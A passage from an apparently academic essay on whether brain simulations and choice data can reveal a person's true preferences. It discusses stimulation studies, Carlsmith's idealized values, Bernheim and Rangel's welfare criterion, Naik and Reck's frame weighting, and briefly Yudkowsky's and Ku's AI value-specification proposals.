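The data are too unsettled to decide between the two accounts. *Stimulating Self-Regulation*, a review, lists a study of 14 people in which a current that normally excites the left prefrontal cortex increased their preference for immediate rewards, the opposite of what both accounts would predict. The set-up also inhibited the right side, so the two effects are hard to separate. Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging* that brain-imaging and lesion studies of patience often seem to contradict each other even when their set-ups are comparable. A complete causal model would clear up much of this. Researchers could use it to see whether the region sends a "stop" signal or a number representing the pension's value, once they had agreed on what would make a signal one or the other.

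### Treatments that change what people want

In the experiments so far, people's choices changed while their judgements stayed the same, but some treatments change both. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, gave 46 chronic procrastinators seven sessions of real or fake electrical stimulation over the left prefrontal cortex. At each session, participants named a real task due the next day. At the start, 16 of the 23 people in each group put their task off. By the end, nobody in the treated group did, compared with 13 in the group given fake stimulation. The treated group's average rating of the outcome's value to them roughly doubled, from 36 to 73, while the other group's rose from 34 to 40. The improvement in behaviour was still present six months later. The tasks also came to seem less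 unpleasant, but statistically the higher value of the outcome accounted for the change in behaviour.

The treatment may have corrected a habit of undervaluing the future, or made people care about things they had not cared about before. Chen and colleagues lean towards correction because they define procrastination as irrational from the start. The participants would probably agree, since hardly anyone is proud of putting off an essay. But their agreement would be a separate fact about what they want, which the electrodes did not measure. If the same current had made contented part-time workers rate promotion twice as highly, the brain data could look the same, but far fewer people would call the change a correction.

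Deep brain stimulation, in which surgically implanted electrodes deliver current continuously, provides stranger cases. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash, which had never meant much to him. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. He was happy with his new taste, and nobody had a reason to object to it. Turning the device on and off shows that the current caused the change, but not whether the man had acquired a preference or uncovered one.

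In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease. Deep brain stimulation gave him back much of his movement, but it also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Without it he was calm and clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off and he was competent to decide. He chose to have it on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

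Anyone who thinks that calm judgement should prevail has to respect his calm decision to spend the rest of his life in a manic state. But the decision doesn't show that he endorsed what he wanted when manic, because he may have accepted the mania in order to walk. He was choosing between two whole conditions, so his choice reveals little about the individual desires that came with each. A simulation could restore his movement without the mania, and asking him again under those conditions would probably be more informative.

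### Whether brain data can discredit a judgement

If researchers found out which brain process produced a judgement, they might be able to argue that the judgement deserves less trust. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who also co-wrote the study of spontaneous giving, has defended an argument of this kind about morality, using two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a switch to send it down a side track where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say that you may pull the switch but may not push the man.

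In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas like these. Dilemmas that involved harming someone in an "up close and personal" way, like the footbridge, produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. Greene later argued that judgements of the form "that is wrong, however much good it does" come largely from automatic emotional reactions, while judgements based on adding up consequences come largely from deliberate reasoning. He took this as a reason to trust judgements based on consequences more.

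The philosopher Selim Berker replied in a 2009 article, *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*. A scan can show that a judgement has an emotional source, but it can't show that emotional sources are unreliable. Perhaps emotions are how people notice that something matters. Berker thought Greene's best argument was that the emotional reaction responds to whether the harm is up close and personal, which is morally irrelevant. However, the claim that this feature is irrelevant comes from thinking about morality, and once someone has accepted it, the argument works regardless of which part of the brain produced the reaction.

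In his 2014 answer, Greene concedes that no scientific finding leads to a moral conclusion without a moral premise, but he argues that the premise can be one nearly everybody already accepts, with science supplying the surprising part. In one set of experiments, about twice as many people approved of pulling a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him. Few of them would have said beforehand that using one's own muscles makes the difference between right and wrong. Once they learn that it affects their judgements, they have a reason to doubt those judgements, and they could not have found that reason by reflection alone.

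This is a fair description of how simulated interventions could help. If the employee's preference for cash turned out to depend on the colour of the form, she would disown it, and she would have needed the simulation to find out. But the trapdoor experiments tested responses to different stories without using a scanner, so they don't support the use of brain data in particular. Berker's point also still holds, since it is her own view about colours that discredits the choice. When people disagree about what is relevant, as they would about her fear after visiting her grandmother, learning that the fear made the difference doesn't settle the disagreement.

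Greene's second argument does depend on the kind of process involved. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions are quick and often good, but only because evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error. None of these has shaped our reactions to a new problem, so it would take a "cognitive miracle" for those reactions to be right. He concludes that people should rely on deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar problems.

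This would sort some of the cases sensibly. The employee is new to choosing pensions, so she should distrust her first impulse and take the hour. The man who has given up drinking has years of bitter experience with wine behind his quick refusal. But his craving also comes from experience, because he learned by trial and error to reach for the glass long before he learned to refuse it. Both reactions are automatic and thoroughly trained, so we can't tell which one the training improved unless we know what the right response would have been.

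## Whether choosing the ideal conditions is a value judgement

Suppose researchers have run every simulation they can think of. They know what the employee chooses in thirty seconds and in an hour, before and after lunch, and when she is frightened or calm. Where her choices conflict, they still have to decide how much weight to give each condition, and they can't work that out from the simulations.

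A few symbols make the argument exact. Let V_c(a) be how valuable option a seems to her in condition c. Let w_c be the weight that the researchers give to that condition, with no weight below zero and all the weights adding up to 1. The overall value of a is then

V(a) = Σ w_c V_c(a),

where Σ means adding up over all the conditions. Calling one condition ideal amounts to giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. To compare a with b, let D_c be V_c(a) − V_c(b), so that a comes out ahead if Σ w_c D_c is above zero. This sum is an average, so it always lies between the smallest D_c and the largest. If a leads in every condition, it leads whatever the weights are. If a leads in one condition and b in another, some weights put a first and others put b first.

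The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), describes a man called Denny who is about to buy a grand piano. Denny knows that if he gave the $10,000 to a malaria charity instead, he could expect to save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, or saw the results for himself, he would want to donate. Suppose the piano leads by 2 when he is calm and the donation leads by 3 after he has imagined the lives. If w is the weight on the calm condition, the piano wins when

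2w − 3(1 − w) > 0,

which means when w is above 0.6. No simulation of Denny contains w.

Even the 2 and the 3 are partly arbitrary. Doubling every number in the vivid condition would raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 without changing any choice Denny makes in that condition. Economists have the same problem when they try to compare how much two people want something.

Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the researchers divide up the conditions. With one calm condition and one vivid one, equal weights favour Denny donating. If the researchers split the calm condition into a calm morning and a calm afternoon, equal weights favour him buying the piano. They could instead weight each condition by how much of his life he spends in it. They can measure that, but no measurement shows that this is the right rule, and it would make a heavy drinker's drunken choices count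 for more than his sober ones. A rule without weights, such as following the choice made after the longest deliberation, also needs a justification.

In Denny's case, vivid imagination seems like an obvious improvement, perhaps because most people approve of the result. Carlsmith also imagines a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

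One way to tell persuasion from brainwashing is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. This would disqualify a hypnotic pattern of pixels that could convince anyone of anything. But people come to love their home towns in much the same way, since someone who grew up elsewhere would have loved a different town. The novel may also pass the test, because it may persuade people by what it says.

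### Three lists of ideal conditions

Proposals for ideal conditions are usually short lists. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in their 2008 book *Nudge*, want to steer people away from decisions they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people we wish we were.

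| | About truth | About reasoning | About character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | The greatest possible care | A suitable state of mind |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Complete information | Full attention, unlimited cognitive abilities | Complete self-control |
| Yudkowsky | Knowing more | Thinking faster | Being more like the people we wish we were, having grown up further together |

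The lists look alike, but they may lead to different conclusions about Denny. He knows the facts and has made no error in reasoning, so he may already meet Harsanyi's conditions. Under Thaler and Sunstein's, he might donate, if full attention includes picturing the people he could save. Under Yudkowsky's, the conclusion depends largely on whether Denny wishes he were more generous.

Reasoning can show that someone's preferences conflict without showing which one to give up. One of Carlsmith's characters, Francene, would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. She pays a little each time she swaps a ticket for one she prefers, so she can end up with her original ticket and less money. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would put New York first. But reversing any one of the three preferences would remove the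 conflict, and each reversal would put a different city first.

"Unlimited cognitive abilities" also means much more than careful thought. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This version can tell him only that the appeal is a bit like happiness, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether his enlarged self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

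The items about character are the hardest to apply without taking sides. Another of his characters is trapped under a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. Most people would say that he needs more self-control. Hardly anyone would say that about Huckleberry Finn, whose failure of will kept Jim free. Anyone who asks for complete self-control must already have some idea which of a person's motives should prevail. "A suitable state of mind" sounds more technical, but it leaves open whether the fear of poverty that the employee feels after seeing her grandmother's cold flat is suitable for choosing a pension.

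Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that society should try to satisfy, and he presented this moral judgement as a separate step after finding out what people truly prefer.

### Three ways to justify a list

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a procedure for idealizing someone: that it is the right one whatever the person thinks, that the person actually favours it, or that they would favour it if they were idealized.

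His best candidate for a procedure that is right whatever the person thinks is full information, or "really understanding" the options. No further fact could help someone who knows everything, so whatever they still have to decide is up to them. He has some sympathy with this argument, but he is assuming that there are no facts about value beyond people's attitudes. On that assumption, if Denny can't work out how to weigh music against strangers' lives from what he knows now, he couldn't work it out from complete knowledge either. The procedure has to specify more, such as how far a simple principle should override a strong intuition.

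One suggestion is to borrow the standards of reasoning that work in physics and mathematics, where people can check the results. If simpler theories are more often true in physics, perhaps we should prefer simple principles in ethics. Carlsmith questions this inference. Preferring simple theories has helped physicists find the truth, but he assumes there is no independent truth about value to find.

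If the person's own attitudes determine the ideal conditions, nobody imposes a standard from outside. The employee might say that she trusts decisions she makes after a good night's sleep and a talk with her sister, and researchers could simulate those conditions. But she might also be torn about whom to trust. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on the best voting method to settle the matter by voting, using the best method. Her answer might also depend on the weather or on what she has been reading, and then the problem of conflicting conditions would recur in choosing the ideal ones.

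Even a clear answer does not explain why attitudes about procedures should overrule other attitudes. Carlsmith's Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not want this. Most people would say the wish represents the real Harriet, but both are her desires, and we may side with the wish only because we disapprove of sadism. Huck might equally wish he felt no sympathy for Jim, and few readers would side with that wish.

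People can also be wrong about procedures. If the employee learned that the method she trusts would make her give up a friendship she cherishes, she could reasonably blame the method. Someone else might favour a procedure that ends inquiry early and leaves them with a false belief for ever. The objection that they would not favour it if they knew more relies on the attitudes they would have if they were idealized.

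That appeal is circular unless something specifies how to idealize them. One could require only that anyone who had gone through a procedure would endorse it. The cases of the altruist and the novel show that this requirement excludes little.

| Procedure | What she values afterwards | What she then thinks of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect without reading the novel | Helping others | Right to leave out a book that would have brainwashed her |
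| Reflect after reading the novel | Her own interests | Right to include a book that opened her eyes |

Both procedures pass, but so would one that brainwashed her into wanting as many paperclips as possible, since she would be glad of it afterwards.

Adding more checks does not help much. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking each step for a thousand years. He can always ask why not a hundred copies, or another layer of checkers. Factual inquiry also rests on some unchecked standards, but bad ones tend to cause trouble eventually, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down. The paperclip enthusiast, by contrast, may never run into anything she would recognise as a failure.

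Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing which of their hypothetical selves to listen to. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. This approach suits someone making their own decision. The employee could read a report of what all her simulated selves chose and then make up her mind. It is less helpful to researchers who want to use the simulations to learn what she values before she decides, or to anyone who has to act for her when she can't.

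### Whether there is a reason to idealize at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questioned whether subjectivists, who hold that a person's attitudes *make* things good for that person, can justify any list of ideal conditions. His main example is a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to change a weak battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be correct even with a weak battery. Subjectivists say that desires determine what is good, so Enoch asks why they correct the desires first.

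Sobel (2009) sets out a dilemma for subjectivists in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. If they count people's actual desires, they get implausible results, such as that it is good for a woman to marry the high-school sweetheart who would make her miserable. If they count only idealized desires, they seem to be using desires to detect values that already exist. Enoch thinks better results are not enough to justify idealizing, because many theories could be adjusted to give the same results. He allows that subjectivists are in a stronger position if they openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value.

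Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to be accurate about, which is what each option would be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best can rinse her mouth between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry for each one. These precautions make sense even though nobody knows the right answer in advance and a flavour is her favourite only because she likes it best. Similarly, a desire that rests on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

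This is a good answer to Enoch, but it supports only some of the conditions on each list. It explains why the employee should know the pension's return and have a realistic idea of old age, but not why she should be calm or have complete self-control. Even the ice-cream test requires only that she be equally hungry for each flavour, without specifying how hungry. If she likes chocolate best when hungry and sorbet best when full, testing her in either state gives an accurate result. Knowing when she will eat the ice cream would settle which test to use, as it did for Fisher's snacks, but a pension isn't consumed at one particular moment.

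Sobel mentions another possible reason to idealize. If the purpose of reason is to find out what is true, then desires based on accurate beliefs are more rational, and preferring them is not arbitrary. But he thinks subjectivists have mostly had the ice-cream kind of reason in mind. Bernard Williams, for example, required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required only that the person imagine the options accurately. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

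Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked a distinction, which Kelley explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021) using Dorsey's 2017 article and related papers. A theory can replace a person's actual values with those they would have under ideal conditions, or it can keep the actual values and use ideal conditions to define what it is to value something. Dorsey takes the second approach. On his view, a person values something if they would believe it was good for them, once their beliefs about their own good were coherent and they had fully considered what the thing might be like. A recovering addict who wants a drug but would not judge it good for him under those conditions does not value it. Similarly, someone who wants to be a philosopher only because she expects fame and money does not value being a philosopher.

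Dorsey's distinction explains why idealising a person need not turn her into someone with different values. But his conditions do not always give one answer. In another of his cases, a person believes that being a philosopher is good for her but that the activities it consists of are not. She can become coherent by changing her mind about the activities or by giving up philosophy, and coherence does not favour either.

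Kelley objects that Dorsey's view relies too heavily on what people believe about their own good. He imagines Felicity, who left a graduate seminar convinced that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She later had a happy marriage, children she loved, close friends and a successful career. Even after full and coherent reflection, she would deny that any of it was good for her, so on Dorsey's view none of it was. This seems wrong. The case also suggests that researchers should be careful about asking a simulated person for a considered verdict, because the answer may reflect a philosophical theory more than anything the person cares about.

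### How much a modest list can do

None of these objections shows that all conditions are equally arbitrary. People with very different aims support the demand for true beliefs. A woman who wants to save and a man who wants to spend will both plan better if they know the correct interest rate, so neither has to give up any aims to accept that demand. Sound inference is useful to both too. It is much harder to find a view about how to live that they would both accept.

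As in Norma's case with the boxes of fruit, correcting a mistake about means adds no new ends. Carlsmith accepts that people can make such mistakes, but points out that few of the interesting cases are like this. He gives eight examples of people whose attitudes seem mistaken, including Denny, Francene and Harriet. Only one of the eight, a man who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know it is a mindless robot, is straightforwardly mistaken about means.

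Some people would reject even accuracy as an ideal condition. Carlsmith mentions someone who deliberately chooses comforting illusions and asks whether their idealized self should have to learn the truth. Requiring that would override something this person wants. But such people are probably rare, and the researchers could use the truth to work out what serves the person's other aims without telling the actual person anything.

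The best defence is that, in the formula at the start, the weights make no difference if one option leads in every condition that anyone takes seriously. Carlsmith accepts a version of this. He argues that few, if any, of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about everything else.

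This defence needs a premise about which conditions count, because someone could simulate a brain injury that made Carlsmith love eating bricks. The researchers have to exclude that condition by giving it a weight of zero. But it is easier to agree that a brain injury does not count than to agree on which state of mind is best. Harsanyi, Thaler, Sunstein and Yudkowsky could all accept the exclusion and keep their separate lists.

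How much agreement there is across the remaining conditions is an empirical question. Most of the experiments on information, time and mood compare only two or three conditions, and many test each person in only one. Averages from two conditions give limits on how many choices would be the same in both. If a share p choose an option in one condition and a share q choose it in the other, the share of choices that agree is

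at least |p + q − 1| and at most 1 − |p − q|.

In the light-bulb experiment, the two shares were about 77 and 65 percent, so between 42 and 88 percent of choices would be the same with and without the cost information. For the lowest offers in the ultimatum game, acceptance rates were 44.7 percent under real stimulation of the right side and 9.3 percent under fake stimulation. If the two groups were otherwise alike, between 46 and 65 percent of those choices would be the same under both conditions. Matching choices are common in both cases, but too many choices would differ to ignore.

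Other results are more encouraging. When people divided money with a stranger, time pressure tended to exaggerate their general leanings rather than reverse them. Agreement between conditions is probably greatest when one option is much better than the other and smallest when the decision is close. Adding conditions can only reduce agreement, since each new one might break a tie in the opposite direction or reverse a comparison on which all the others agreed. So researchers may be able to use simulations to tell the employee with some confidence that she should not refuse a pension that costs her nothing, but the simulations are less likely to agree on whether she should save 8 or 12 percent of her salary.

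### Two meanings of "normative"

Armstrong and Mindermann's term "normative assumption" covers two kinds of premise. Some are about rationality, or how people should form beliefs or choose means, such as "a choice that rests on a false belief about the payout should count for less". Others are about the good, or what is worth wanting, such as "security in old age matters more than holidays". Someone can accept the premise about the payout without any opinion about holidays.

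The weighting argument shows that researchers need some premise that the data do not supply, but not that this premise must be about the good. For example, they could give no weight to choices based on false beliefs, which favours no particular way of life. That rule is still normative, because it specifies which choices *should* count. According to Sobel, Hallvard Lillehammer makes a similar objection to subjectivists who defend idealization as a matter of rationality. He argues that "rational" is itself a normative notion, so they have not explained value in purely non-normative terms. A brain simulation would therefore still require a normative premise, but that may not bother people who only wanted to avoid telling the employee how to live.

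They should be more concerned about the items on character, and about any procedure for resolving conflicts between ends. Suppose the saver and the spender have to agree on the mood in which the employee should choose, and they know that she picks the pension when frightened of poverty and the cash when calm. The saver may say that fear makes her see clearly, and the spender may say that calm does. Each can present this as a view about rationality, although it favours what they already thought she should do.

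Researchers can test part of the disagreement by asking the simulated employee, in both moods, how likely she is to be poor at eighty, and comparing her answers with the statistics. If fear makes her estimate far too high, they need only a premise about rationality to discount the frightened choice. If her estimates are equally accurate in both moods, but poverty matters more to her when she is frightened, there is no false belief to correct. To prefer one mood, the researchers would then need a view about how much poverty should matter to her, or about whose opinion on that should count.

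Denny is harder to classify. He has the number of lives right in both conditions, but Sobel could say that a man who can't picture the deaths does not fully understand what he is choosing. If so, imagining them corrects a kind of ignorance, and he should imagine playing the piano just as vividly before he decides. Others will say that he already understood and imagining the deaths made him more compassionate. On that view, giving more weight to his vivid condition is a judgement that he ought to care more about strangers.

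## Attempts to avoid choosing the conditions by hand

Researchers who don't want to decide how much Denny should care about strangers could try to avoid choosing how to weigh his conditions. They could report only the comparisons that have the same result in every condition, as the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose. Or they could use the standards in Denny's own brain to set the weights, as June Ku designed MetaEthical.AI to do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead specified the conditions himself.

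### Keeping only what holds in every frame

The criterion Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2009 deals with *frames*, features of how someone presents or makes a choice that can change the choice without changing the options. Researchers first decide in which frames a person's choices merit deference. Option x is then better for the person than option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y in those frames when x is available. If the employee takes the pension in some of these frames and the cash in others, researchers leave the comparison open.

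Bernheim supports the criterion with a theorem. He wants a ranking to meet three requirements:

- It contains no circles.
- If the person never chooses y when x is available, x ranks above y.
- If the person chooses y in a frame that merits deference, nothing else on offer ranks above y. Otherwise the choice was a mistake, and researchers should already have excluded it.

Only P* meets all three. A ranking that respects consistent choices has to include every comparison in P*. It can't include any others. If P* doesn't put x above y, then the person chose y over x in some admitted frame, so the ranking can't put x above y.

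Francene's case shows how P* avoids circular rankings. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she picks New York when all three are available. She has now chosen each of New York and Los Angeles when the other was available, so P* leaves that pair unranked. It still ranks New York above San Francisco, and San Francisco above Los Angeles.

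For prices, the criterion gives ranges. The chocolate bidder offers €30 to €50 for milk chocolate and €20 to €40 for dark, depending on which number he has just heard. If the frames with either number merit deference, he is better off buying milk chocolate for less than €30 and worse off paying more than €50, and the criterion doesn't settle the prices in between. If only the frame without an announced number merits deference, milk chocolate is worth €40 to him and dark is worth €30.

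Although the ranges overlap, P* ranks milk above dark. He bids €10 more for milk whichever number he hears, so at equal prices he would presumably never choose dark. But this holds only while the auctioneer says "sweet" and "sour". The table shows the results for a man whose bids reverse when the auctioneer says "milk" and "dark" instead.

| Frames that merit deference | Milk | Dark | Better for him |
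|---|---|---|---|
| "Sweet" and "sour", after hearing 60 or 0 | €30–€50 | €20–€40 | Milk |
| "Sweet" and "sour", no number | €40 | €30 | Milk |
| Either description, after hearing 60 or 0 | €20–€50 | €20–€50 | Undecided |
| "Milk" and "dark", no number | €30 | €40 | Dark |

Including more frames can only widen the ranges, so a simulated brain makes the criterion less informative unless researchers also have a good way to exclude frames.

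### What counts as a frame

Before excluding any frames, researchers have to separate them from the options. Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who orders his lunch a week ahead. He may pick a salad if he orders at 1 pm, just after eating, and a sandwich if he orders at 4 pm, when he is hungry. If Norman cares only about the food, the time of ordering is a frame. But he might also care about what he orders and when. His two orders would then be choices between different options, and neither would help an assistant who had to order for him.

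Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the circumstances in which they choose, except where these affect what they get. His reason is practical, since without this assumption a person's choices can't directly guide anyone who acts for them. The assumption also rules out the idea that the chocolate bidder enjoys naming a price close to a number he has just heard. The assumption may well be true of him, but its usefulness isn't evidence that it is.

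Even complete agreement across frames can mislead. Bernheim's 2008 lecture *Behavioral Welfare Economics* describes a man who splits a prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. He might be happier if someone else simply gave him the whole prize. Offering to let someone else decide doesn't reveal this, because he would feel responsible for accepting. He could choose the equal split every time, so that P* ranked it first, and still be happier if he were given the whole prize. In the lecture, Bernheim avoids this difficulty by defining welfare directly in terms of choice. That makes the criterion easier to apply, but someone who wants to know what the man values may think it leaves out the most important part.

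Inattention can also produce false agreement. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) discusses an objection from earlier work that someone might prefer x′ to x but notice only x whenever both are available. If the employee's best pension fund always appears on page four of the form, she may never choose it. Researchers with a simulated brain could move it to page one, but they would have to think of doing so.

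### Which frames to exclude

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, which they infer from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circularity by defining a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions. The choice must be based on an understanding of the options that conflicts with information the person has (*characterization failure*), and the person would choose a different available option without that failure. He and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but look only to the left before stepping into the road. A visitor who says "I thought it was safe to cross", and who waits for the traffic whenever he looks both ways, has made a mistake by this definition.

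Bernheim applies the definition to two investments. One is $10 that grows by 6 percent a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ is 23.97. If a man would pay more for the second, the description affects him, but this doesn't show which price is wrong. If he also fails a test on compound interest, researchers have grounds for excluding his price for the first investment and keeping his price for the second.

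He used such pairs in a 2015 experiment with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi. A lesson on compound interest improved people's knowledge and, on average, moved their prices in the direction that should have helped. But it did not make them better off overall, because they had responded to the motivational parts of the lesson and not to its substance, and so changed their prices indiscriminately. The lesson would have looked like a success if judged only by test scores and average prices.

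Bernheim's standard is strict. In a well-known study, shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax, and the researchers treated the choices made with ordinary tags as mistakes. Bernheim objects that the study's own survey showed that shoppers knew about the taxes. The tax-inclusive tags may have changed what shoppers thought about without correcting any misunderstanding.

The same standard doesn't easily exclude the numbers announced in the chocolate auction. The bidder knows what chocolate is like, and hearing "60" needn't give him a false belief about it. Excluding the numbers therefore still requires the normative assumption that a random number shouldn't affect a price.

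In a 2004 paper on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel also used evidence about mental processes to exclude frames. They cited research on the mesolimbic dopamine system, a brain circuit that learns how strongly cues predict later rewards. Addictive drugs make it overestimate that connection, so they excluded choices that addicts make around drug-related cues. For a man addicted to alcohol, this would exclude what he chooses while looking at a glass of wine, but not what he decided before he saw it.

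This is a better use of brain data than tracing a judgement to an emotional area, because the evidence is about whether a signal is accurate. But a signal can be inaccurate only if it is a forecast. If the same activity were part of how much the man wants the wine, he would have a strong desire rather than a false belief. The interpretation therefore depends on whether the activity is a forecast or part of the desire, and the recordings don't show which it is.

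Bernheim doesn't extend the argument to impatience in general. Many economists treat a special preference for immediate rewards as a bias and judge people's welfare by their long-term plans. Bernheim points out that one could equally believe in living for the moment, and he wonders whether the usual view is just "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them".

His definition also doesn't help if the employee's fear of poverty changes what she wants without distorting her estimates. Both frames then merit deference, so the definition leaves the pension and the cash unranked.

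### When frames disagree but the answer hardly changes

Conflicting frames matter less in some problems than in others. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov applied the criterion to 401(k) plans, a type of American workplace pension. Employers set a default contribution rate that applies unless an employee opts out. Changing that rate, for example from 0 to 3 percent of salary, strongly affects how much people save.

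In the frame where employees normally decide, they act as if opting out were extremely burdensome. Many explanations of this behaviour imply that the apparent burden would be very small in other frames, such as one where people commit a day in advance. Bernheim and his co-authors found that the best default depends surprisingly little on which frame counts, because only the people who opt out bear the burden, and those people act as if it were much smaller.

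Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 employees keep the default and act as if opting out would cost them $2,000, while the other 40 opt out and act as if it costs $100. The average apparent cost is $1,240 per employee. But only the 40 who opt out incur this cost, so counting it in full instead of ignoring it lowers estimated total welfare by $4,000, or $40 per employee.

This finding can help an employer choose a default for a whole workforce, but it is less helpful for determining whether a particular employee kept the default because she wanted that rate or because she dreaded the paperwork.

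### Giving weights to frames

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with frames in place of voters, shows that a rule that gives an answer in every case must give up some other desirable property. Suppose a rule takes each frame's ranking of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, and combines them into a single complete and consistent ranking. Suppose it also respects unanimity, and compares any two options only by how each frame ranks those two. Arrow proved that such a rule must copy one particular frame, whatever the rankings in the others. Calling one condition ideal also means copying one frame. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by allowing the ranking to be incomplete.

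Another view is that what is good for the employee depends on the frame, so that the pension is better for her when she is frightened and the cash is better when she is calm. Her choices would then never be mistakes, which is hard to believe when hidden advertising has influenced them. One could defer to her choices only when she knows what is influencing them, but a man tempted by a glass of wine in front of him knows what is influencing him, and his choice may still be a mistake. This view also doesn't help the person who designs her pension form, because the design helps determine the frame.

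Naik and Reck instead use more information than rankings. They assume that in one frame, the *normative frame*, people choose what they should, but that nobody knows which frame it is. If ψ(θ) is the probability that frame θ is the normative one, and u(x, θ) is the value of x according to choices in that frame, the value of x is

W(x) = Σ ψ(θ) u(x, θ).

This has the same form as the weighted sum over Denny's conditions, but the weights represent uncertainty about which frame is right. If several sets of weights are plausible, Naik and Reck suggest the cautious rule of calculating W(x) for each set and choosing the option whose lowest result is highest.

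Suppose a friend wants to buy milk chocolate for the bidder and thinks it could really be worth €30, €40 or €50 to him. If the friend gives these three views equal weight, the friend should pay up to €40. If the friend is cautious and considers any weights plausible, the limit depends on an extra assumption. If the bidder would be equally well off *without* the chocolate on all three views, buying it might make him only €30 better off, so the friend should pay up to €30. If he would be equally well off *with* the chocolate on all three views, going without it might leave him €50 worse off, so the friend should pay up to €50. No choice the bidder makes could show which assumption is true.

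Naik and Reck recognise this problem but do not claim to have solved it. Their calculation needs a starting situation in which the person is equally well off, and extra money adds the same value, under every frame.

Even so, their approach can rule out some risky policies. An employer could set a pension default so extreme that almost everyone opts out and makes an active choice. That policy may be attractive if people's reluctance to opt out is only a bias. But if opting out is a real burden, the policy imposes it on nearly everyone. A default at the rate people would choose if opting out were no burden is more robust, because it does reasonably well on both views.

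Naik and Reck also consider someone who always gives extra weight to the present. If a planner gives equal weight to this person's "selves" at different times, the planner favours the person's long-term interests, whether or not the focus on the present is a bias. For example, suppose there are three days, and each day's self values that day at 1 and each of the other two at 0.7. Adding up the three selves gives every day a weight of 2.4, so the preference for the present disappears. But if each self ignores days that have already passed, the weights are 1, 1.7 and 2.4, and the last day counts most. The result therefore depends on whether people still care about their past, and choices can't reveal this because nobody can choose what has already happened.

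It is also unclear what the probabilities refer to. If people weigh their aims afresh for each choice, as Bernheim suspects, there may be no normative frame to be uncertain about. A weight of 0.7 on the employee's calm choices would then be a judgment about how much calm *should* count.

### Letting the person's own standards set the weights

Ku's MetaEthical.AI takes these weights from the person's brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes it as a computer program that defines the goal an ethical AI should pursue. Ku wrote it as code to make the philosophical theory exact. Nobody can run it in full because it assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. At one stage, automated tests covered about 42 percent of its procedures.

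The program begins by finding a *decision algorithm* that the brain carries out, which describes the person in terms of beliefs and preferences. A translation f turns each brain state s into a state of this algorithm. Let B be one step in the brain and D one step in the algorithm. In simplified form, the translation has to satisfy

f(B(s)) = D(f(s)).

Letting the brain take a step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the algorithm take a step.

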